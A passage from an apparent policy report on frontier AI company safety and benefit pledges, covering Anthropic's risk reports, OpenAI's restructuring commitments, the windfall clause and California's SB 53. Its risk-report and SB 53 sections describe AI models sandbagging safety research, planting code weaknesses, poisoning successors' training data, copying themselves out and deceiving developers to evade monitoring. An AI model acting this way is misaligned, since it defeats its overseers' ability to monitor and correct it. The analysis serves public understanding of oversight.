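The broadest attack came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build AI able to improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accused the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and of lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests.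 It concluded that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, reported that the organisers cited the February decision to drop the unilateral pause. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety said it was challenging a disconnect between the company's branding and its conduct.

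More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze. Nate Soares, who heads an institute that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who became known online for arguing that AI should advance as fast as possible. Soares and Verdon are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead, and the statement doesn't propose a policy.

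The word "quietly" is unfair to the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced and explained on its website. It fits the smaller revisions better, since few people read changelogs. The accusation about racing is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic describes the danger in much the same terms as its critics. But the statement doesn't say whether any rival is safer. The Future of Life Institute, whose president and chair both signed it, had ranked Anthropic first of nine companies four months earlier, although even the most careful company in an industry can be unsafe.

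Anthropic's chief executive gave his side of the argument in an essay the same month, though not in reply to the statement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that a leading company can get its competitors to adopt better practices, because they copy whatever attracts staff and customers. He admitted that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that Anthropic had made "many mistakes". He said it had also given up revenue, and at times much of its lead, for its mission. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first, but he now wanted laws that would slow development. He listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken in the meantime, including a 14-day waiting period. These steps are not yet part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, whose current version dates from July.

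### What the risk reports reveal about loss of control

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first under the new policy, is about a hundred pages long and covers four dangers: sabotage by AI models, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It discusses loss of control mainly under sabotage, which it defines as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

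The report describes eight ways this could happen. For example, a model could deliberately do poor work on safety research, hide weaknesses in code for a later model to exploit, or poison the training data of its successors. It could also copy itself outside the company and operate on its own.

Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". It argued that experience with earlier models gave little reason to expect dangerous goals in Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and that tests had found none that the model pursued consistently. It also argued that the model wasn't capable enough to have fooled those tests, and that it had only a limited ability to carry out long tasks or to reason in ways that people couldn't see. Monitoring and security controls provided further protection.

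The last two parts depend on the model's weaknesses, so they become less convincing as the model improves. Anthropic's report says that if models routinely did major technical work with very little human oversight, sabotage on this scale would be "highly plausible", and would depend on the models' goals and on how well people monitored them. It also says staff already used Opus 4.6 heavily for coding.

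Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the work kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. Readers can follow that argument but can't check all the evidence. Anthropic removed one appendix completely, including its title, so the public doesn't know what it covered.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covered the section on automated research but not the one on sabotage. METR, which had access to some unpublished material, said the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. This does not mean METR thought the risk was high. METR published the original review and an updated version in May, and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly.

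The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents and disclosed a more powerful internal model that it did not plan to release. In the report, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model has severe hidden misalignment affecting everything it does, but if one did, the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

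Anthropic also admitted in the August report that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported, and it downgraded a safety verdict it had given itself in February. Such filters are among the few protections Anthropic promises to maintain whatever its rivals do. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the 186-page document, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to expect little from these reports, since Anthropic revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. He added that this assumed the company wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

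METR again reviewed the section on automated research and published its findings on 5 November, twelve weeks after the report came out. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the review, but METR was entitled to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. Readers can therefore tell when evidence is missing, though they still have to trust METR's judgement of it.

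Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. A company meets this threshold if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year made training nine times more effective, a doubled year would make it 81 times more effective. Anthropic had revised this definition in April and again in July, when it clarified that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI's help.

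The announcement came in a filing for the share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic based its finding on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for its newest model, dated the day before the announcement, Anthropic said that model had probably not met the threshold. The distinction could affect outside review, because the policy requires a full review when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the report that readers can't judge its conclusions. A finding about future models doesn't clearly trigger that requirement. Since April, the Trust has also had the power to request a review at any time.

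### Who can change the policy

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board has to ask the Trust's opinion but doesn't need its consent, even to change the clauses that give the Trust its powers. For example, the board could remove the rule that the Trust must approve a risk report that relies heavily on rivals' conduct. The Trust has some influence over such a decision through its role in choosing directors.

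Anthropic must publish a new version of the policy, with a changelog, on or before the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. Employees can report breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures. Both measures help enforce the policy in force at the time, but neither prevents Anthropic from changing it with the board's proper approval.

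Probably no one outside Anthropic could have stopped the February rewrite. The company had promised the public that it would pause, but it had not put that promise in a contract, and a company that openly announces a weaker policy is not deceiving anyone about its new terms.

California's SB 53 was already in force by then, but it holds a company only to the framework the company currently has in place. Anthropic also says it uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond the Responsible Scaling Policy or differ from it. A breach of the policy therefore may not be a breach of the framework that California can enforce.

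OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks also take rivals' actions into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its February 2025 version, treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says that the company may make its own adoption of them depend on whether others adopt them too. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place unless the company announces an exception, so outsiders would at least know when it had used one. Anthropic can go ahead without announcing an exception because its current policy no longer contains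 a general promise to stop.

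## Pledges to share the benefits of AI, and OpenAI's agreements with two states

Anthropic was free to drop its promise to pause because it had made that promise to the public at large. OpenAI is less free to drop some of its promises. It began as a charity, and before it could restructure in October 2025 it had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who can sue a charity that abandons its purpose. They obtained detailed commitments on safety and on who controls the company, but much less on sharing the benefits of AI, which OpenAI has always given as its reason for existing.

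### What OpenAI has promised since 2016

OpenAI's best-known benefit pledge is in its 2018 Charter, which says the company's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI committed to use any influence it gained over AGI "for the benefit of all", and to avoid uses that would "unduly concentrate power". It also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is normally a legal duty to put someone else's interests first, but humanity as a whole can't go to court to enforce one.

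The Charter's most unusual clause commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This clause is more specific than the Charter's pledges on sharing benefits, but OpenAI would judge whether its conditions were met. If a rival announced that it was a year from AGI, OpenAI could reply that it was closer itself, or that the rival wasn't careful enough to qualify.

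American charities also describe their mission in their yearly tax filings. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) compared the wording in each of OpenAI's filings. In the first, for 2016, OpenAI wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" and called itself "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Both phrases lasted until the filing for 2023. In the filing for 2024, published in November 2025, OpenAI replaced the statement with a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

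Gioino focuses on the removal of the word "safely" and quotes Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, who expects it to be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety if the mission doesn't mention it. The change matters at least as much for benefits. A company could plausibly satisfy the new sentence by selling everyone a useful product, while the old one included the goal of spreading the gains evenly. The new sentence is the mission from the 2018 Charter, so OpenAI was bringing its tax form into line with what it had been telling the public for years.

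Altman's April 2026 principles include one called "Universal prosperity", which describes a future "where everyone can have an excellent life". He expects people to create much of this prosperity themselves once they have cheap and powerful AI. He adds that governments "may need to consider new economic models" so that everyone shares in the gains, which leaves any redistribution to governments. He also attributes OpenAI's enormous purchases of computing power to its belief in universal prosperity, since more infrastructure should make AI cheaper. More infrastructure may well have that effect, but this reasoning lets OpenAI count its ordinary expansion as progress on the pledge.

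Another of the principles, "Democratization", commits OpenAI to resisting the concentration of power "in the hands of the few". Altman wants key decisions about AI to go through democratic processes and not be left to AI labs alone. He doesn't name any decision that OpenAI would hand over.

The principles do not repeat the promise to stop and assist a rival, but OpenAI has not withdrawn it, and has agreed with California to keep publishing the Charter, which contains the promise. Euronews (2026) slightly overstated the change when it concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman still foresees periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before proceeding.

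The latest statement, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), is a plan from June 2026 that gives OpenAI three goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up the economy while "working to ensure the gains are widely shared", and to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone* gives the plan's title as "Built to benefit everyone: our plan".) The plan gives no date for the personal AGI. Its only date is March 2028, by which time Altman and Pachocki believe AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research.

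| Promise | Amount | Recipient | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, 2018: use influence over AGI for everyone's benefit | None | All of humanity | None |
| Charter, 2018: stop competing and assist a rival | None | A careful project close to AGI | None, though the suggested trigger looks two years ahead |
| Tax filings for 2016 to 2023: distribute benefits widely and evenly | None | Humanity | None |
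| Principles, April 2026: an excellent life | None | Everyone | None |
| Plan, June 2026: an opportunity for a "meaningful share" of prosperity | "Meaningful" | Everyone | None |
| Plan, June 2026: a personal AGI | One each | Everyone on Earth | None |

### The foundation's stake and what it has paid out

When OpenAI restructured, its charitable arm made pledges with specific figures. The restructuring changed how the public was supposed to profit from OpenAI's success.

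From 2019 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit business. Investors could earn only up to a cap, and any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. If an investor put in $1 billion under a cap of 100 times that sum and the investment earned $300 billion, the investor would keep $100 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $200 billion. This arrangement made it harder to raise money. According to Gioino, OpenAI's investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company restructured and removed the caps.

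OpenAI's first proposal, in December 2024, would have let the business run itself and left the nonprofit to do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. After the two attorneys general intervened, OpenAI kept the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). The foundation gave up its claim to profits above the caps in exchange for ordinary shares and a warrant, which entitles it to more of them if the shares' value rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

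*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, puts the nonprofit's old equity at about 2%, based on press reports, and its new stake at 26%. The old stake, however, came with all the profit above the caps. OpenAI has not disclosed the final caps or the number of shares in the warrant, so outsiders can't calculate whether the foundation gained overall. The critics doubt that it did. The foundation is probably better off if OpenAI does moderately well and worse off if OpenAI becomes one of the most profitable companies in history, which is the outcome the caps were designed for. The critics also dislike the warrant's target because it gives the foundation a financial reason to favour speed when the public might prefer caution.

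In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), valued the foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies the whole company was worth about $500 billion. At a valuation of $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $260 billion. If OpenAI then issued new shares equal to a tenth of the existing ones, the stake would shrink to 23.6%, or $236 billion at the same valuation.

No one has received any of this money. The foundation can spend its stake only by selling shares, borrowing against them or collecting dividends, and if OpenAI's valuation halves, so does the value of the stake. Selling shares would also weaken the foundation's control of the company. Shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote. If each share carries one vote, the other owners, who hold 74%, need nine out of ten of their own votes to reach two thirds without the foundation. If the foundation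 sold half its stake to pay for grants, they would need only about three quarters.

The New York Times obtained the OpenAI Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's report that the foundation had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025 and ended the year as the largest charity in the country. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides the $167 billion into $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion of rights to more. That year the foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held by December.

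The foundation has given money faster since then. In March 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. By early December, the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, 2026). It therefore approved the promised sum more than three months before the year ended, but still has to pay out the rest.

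The larger pledge, which Taylor announced at the restructuring, is for $25 billion. It covers health and "AI resilience", meaning technical work to help society withstand the risks of AI. It has no timetable, and at $1 billion a year the foundation would take 25 years to fulfil it. The OpenAI Foundation does not count as a private foundation, so it is exempt from the American law that requires most private foundations to distribute roughly 5% of their assets each year. On $167 billion, that would be more than $8 billion a year.

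The foundation has decent reasons to start slowly. It had almost no money at the beginning of 2025, it spent much of 2026 hiring, and careless grants on this scale could do harm. But OpenAI's leaders expect AI to transform research and the economy within a few years. If they are right, much of the need for this money will come early.

OpenAI's most easily checked benefit pledge is also one of its smallest. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation named 163 nonprofits that would share $50 million from its People-First AI Fund. According to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), recipients are free to choose any AI tool or none. This partly addresses a concern in Not For Private Gain's statement that the foundation might favour grants that win customers for ChatGPT. All the recipients are in the United States, so the fund does little for people in other countries.

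### What OpenAI owes Delaware and California

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit. For OpenAI, that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Either attorney general could have gone to court to oppose the restructuring, but Delaware issued a statement of no objection, with conditions, and California signed a six-page agreement with OpenAI.

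The most important terms concern safety. The directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance its public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. But on safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission. This rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, and OpenAI can't change it without the foundation's written approval.

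The OpenAI foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how the company develops and releases its models. It can order extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is below the danger thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but can't be a member of that board.

Suppose OpenAI's tests put a new model just under one of those thresholds, a competitor is about to release something similar, and managers want to go ahead. The committee can still stop the release, and its members aren't allowed to consider the lost revenue. If they approved the release to protect revenue, an attorney general could sue them for neglecting their duty to the mission, but would need evidence of their reasons. The agreements don't require the committee to publish any. Not For Private Gain called for the states to require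 written records made at the time of each decision.

Several other promises became duties in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the foundation's strategy committee twice a year.
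- The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission, a sale of control or a move out of California.
- The company must give the foundation the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs, free of charge.

The last of these is a real transfer of benefits, since the foundation's board decides if the two sides disagree about what is reasonable. But neither state required the foundation to spend the $25 billion, or any other sum, by any date. The California agreement requires the foundation to carry out its charitable purpose, and an attorney general could presumably act if it left its money unspent indefinitely, though it would be hard to say how long a delay would justify action.

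The Charter's status is uncertain. Delaware requires the company to use the Charter's principles in carrying out its mission, and a lawyer in the attorney general's office called this one of the key concessions. California's version requires the company to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles" it will use. Not For Private Gain argues that the clause on assisting a rival would bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. An attorney general could cite the Charter as evidence of what the mission means, but probably couldn't get a court to order OpenAI to help a competitor.

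Only the states can enforce these agreements. California's applies only to the two parties that signed it, so a member of the public who thinks OpenAI has broken it can do little more than write to the attorney general. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, which makes it far harder to drop than a safety framework. The agreement sets no fines, and the state would have to ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. It would first have to establish what some of the terms mean. For instance, the committee's full powers are set out in a September 2024 document that OpenAI has not made public. The threat of a lawsuit is still credible, since California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a break-in by its AI agents.

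Critics doubt that the foundation will use its powers. When the agreements came out, all but one of its directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. One obvious counterexample is that the nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023. But he was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left, which may have taught their successors to be careful.

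Both states wanted a second director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the foundation's board within a year. On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had joined its board. If he stays off the company's board, his appointment meets Delaware's condition. California's agreement is worded slightly differently and calls for "at least one current" director of the foundation to serve only there. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed, so on a strict reading, someone who was a director then would have to leave the company's board.

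### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original promise himself. He helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million in its first years. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, for breach of charitable trust. Such a claim rests on the idea that someone who accepts money for a charitable purpose has to use it for that purpose. Musk argued that he had paid for a nonprofit that would work for the good of humanity, and that Altman and Brockman had turned it into a business and enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, of helping them.

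After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years from the time he knew enough to bring a claim, and the jury found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims "as untimely", Fortune (2026) reported. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

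The jurors stopped at the first question on their form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They did not decide whether the founders' early statements created a charitable trust, or whether building a business broke it. They also never considered Microsoft's part or OpenAI's defence. OpenAI had argued that Musk himself behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival company, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

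The case therefore left open whether OpenAI kept its promise and whether a donor can enforce one like it. It also showed that a pledge with no deadline is hard to sue over, because there is no obvious day on which the company breaks it. A donor who sues at the first sign of change may have little evidence, but waiting for proof may mean missing the time limit, as Musk did. Musk was also unusually well placed to sue, with $38 million in donations and ample money for lawyers. Someone who had only read the Charter and believed it would have had a much weaker claim.

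### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues from GovAI, then part of the University of Oxford, describes a benefit pledge meant to be enforceable in court. A company would agree by contract, well in advance, to give away a share of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large. The contract would set its profit thresholds relative to world economic output, so they would rise as the economy grew.

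The report illustrates this with a sliding scale that, like income tax, applies each rate only to the profits within its band. The dollar figures here are based on a world economy of $100 trillion a year, which is a little low but makes the arithmetic easy.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Share given away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $100 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $100 billion to $1 trillion | 1% |
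| 1% to 10% | $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $10 trillion | 50% |

A company with $500 billion in profit would pay 1% of the $400 billion above the first threshold, or $4 billion. With $2 trillion in profit, it would pay $9 billion on the second band and $200 billion on the third, a total of $209 billion. OpenAI would currently owe nothing. Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026, according to EconoTimes, so its profit would be below the first threshold even if it had no costs.

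The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake could bring in more than this, but only if OpenAI's directors decided to pay dividends. If OpenAI made $2 trillion and paid all of it out, the foundation would receive $520 billion. Growing companies, however, often pay no dividends for decades. A windfall clause, by contrast, would create a debt that fell due every year.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors may pledge shareholders' money in this way, because American corporate law gives them wide discretion over charitable gifts that plausibly help the company. A company that signed early might gain goodwill from staff, customers and governments. It would also give up little in expectation, since it would probably never earn enough to have to pay. The reason to sign years ahead is that the promise becomes very expensive once a company expects to earn the trillion dollars, and its shareholders then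 have good reason to resist.

Others would prefer governments to tax the profits, so that voters can decide how to spend the money. The usual reply is that governments spend most of their revenue at home, while AI could put people out of work in countries with no AI company to tax. A clause could direct money to those countries and operate alongside ordinary taxes. But it would also give a great deal of power to the unelected people who chose the recipients.

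A clause might also put careful companies at a competitive disadvantage if they signed and careless ones didn't. The signers would have less to gain from winning and might find it harder to raise money. The scale reduces this effect by exempting profits until they are enormous, but doesn't remove it, because investors who put huge sums into AI may be betting on profits that large.

Enforcement is the most difficult problem. Courts in the United States and Britain generally won't enforce a bare promise to make a gift, so the company needs someone to promise something in return. Rival companies could exchange promises by signing together. A company might still move its profits to an affiliate that hadn't signed, or spend so heavily on new data centres that it reported no profit. A careful contract can cover the whole corporate group and define profit strictly. It is less clear what a contract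 could do if a company earned a tenth of the world's income and refused to pay, since that company might be more powerful than the court. No leading AI company is known to have signed a windfall clause, and OpenAI has given up its profit caps, the nearest thing to one.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors, some of whom are chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, have to balance that purpose against shareholders' interests. None of this obliges the company to give anything away, and it has no equivalent of the OpenAI Foundation, which holds a large stake in OpenAI's business.

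Anthropic's most specific benefit pledge comes from its founders as individuals. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei wrote that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. He also wrote that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company had committed to match those donations. The founders' pledge specifies a proportion, which OpenAI's principles do not, but Amodei gave no recipients or dates. Because the pledge covers the founders' personal wealth, Anthropic would not be breaking a promise of its own if a founder backed out.

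Google DeepMind says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Its parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary company with no public purpose in its charter, and no charity has a reserved claim on its profits. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won two of its researchers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The company nonetheless lets biologists anywhere look up more than 200 million of AlphaFold's predictions for free. None of Google's public promises requires it to do the same with its next discovery.

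## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Companies that missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework faced no legal penalty. In California, a large frontier developer now breaks the law if it fails to publish a framework or doesn't follow the one it published. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which begin to apply in January 2027. All three states let the company decide most of what its framework contains. Congress could override all three laws.

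### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. SB 53 mentions "due care" only in its opening findings, where the phrase creates no duty. In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature also explained why voluntary frameworks were not enough: "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Some industry groups, including TechNet, still opposed the bill unless it was amended, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

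The thresholds are fairly hard to get around. The limit of 10^26 operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay below it by splitting training into stages. The $500 million revenue threshold for "large" developers includes affiliated companies, so a rich parent company can't avoid it by putting its AI lab in a small subsidiary. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after, whether to update these definitions.

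Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
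- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The last item covers loss of control, but only if it could lead to harm on that scale. For example, an AI agent copying itself onto rented servers and staying there quietly would count as a catastrophic risk only if it could foreseeably end in a disaster. Harm that builds up over many small incidents doesn't count, however large the total.

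A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and its security against theft of model weights. The framework must also cover the risks from models that only the company's staff use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

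SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report for each new frontier model before or when they release it. Google's first safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been late under this rule. Calling the model "experimental" probably wouldn't have excused the delay, because the law exempts only models that a company shares mainly so that outsiders can develop or evaluate them. The report can be short. A large developer must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but it doesn't have to name the evaluators.

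Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with model weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

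Companies may redact the documents they publish as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The law doesn't assign anyone to check the redactions.

Employees are most likely to notice a breach, but SB 53 protects only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not silence or punish these employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Reports to journalists aren't covered. Other employees, such as a programmer on another team, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large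 developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

An employee who suffers retaliation for making a report can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, which are capped at $1 million per violation. OpenAI was taking in about that much revenue every ten minutes in November 2026. Maximum fines under the EU's AI Act are far higher because they can rise with a company's worldwide turnover. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company releases a model without a safeguard it promised and leaves it online for a month, the attorney general might claim a single violation or one for each day.

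The penalties apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with lower revenue must still publish basic transparency reports, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

### How a company becomes liable for its own framework

SB 53 gives a company's own promises legal force in five steps:

1. The company writes a framework covering the ten subjects. It chooses the thresholds, tests and safeguards.
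2. It publishes the framework on its website.
3. It must then do what the framework describes.
4. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is doing so.
5. If it breaks the framework or misleads the public about it, the attorney general can ask a court to fine it.

Suppose a company's framework promises that, before each release, two outside groups will test whether the new model can help with biological weapons. If a rival announces a launch and the company releases its model after only one group has finished, it has broken its framework, and therefore the law, even if the model turns out to be harmless. Announcing that it followed the framework may be a second violation. The company could have avoided both by first amending the framework to require only one group, then publishing the change and its reasons within 30 days.

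SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith doesn't cover failures to follow the framework. A developer can therefore still be fined for an honest mistake, although the amount depends on how severe the violation was.

This arrangement may reward vague frameworks. If the company had promised only to "involve outside experts where appropriate", it could have released the model after one group's tests, or perhaps none, without breaking its promise. The attorney general can enforce every precise sentence, as a company's lawyers will presumably point out. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, the watchdog group that graded companies' Seoul frameworks, has called the standard low. He told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that all a company has to do is "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate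 honestly about it".

A company can also keep its detailed promises separate from those it makes to comply with the law, and Anthropic already keeps some of its legal compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

A framework can be so vague that it breaks the law, because the attorney general can seek a penalty if a company fails to publish a "compliant document". A page stating that the company takes security seriously arguably doesn't describe how it approaches security. Other duties apply however vague the framework is. A company must still publish the results of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and it can't lie about them. A company that already has a specific framework must publicly justify any material weakening of it.

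Another reply is that writing the thresholds and safeguards into the statute would also cause problems. Anthropic found it hard to specify safeguards years ahead for its own future models, and a legislature would know less about those models and take longer to correct its mistakes.

These replies show that vagueness has limits and drawbacks. But SB 53 gives companies no legal reason to be more specific than the minimum it requires, which is unclear.

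### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute under SB 53 depended on this kind of ambiguity. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level.

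Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law. Nolan reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

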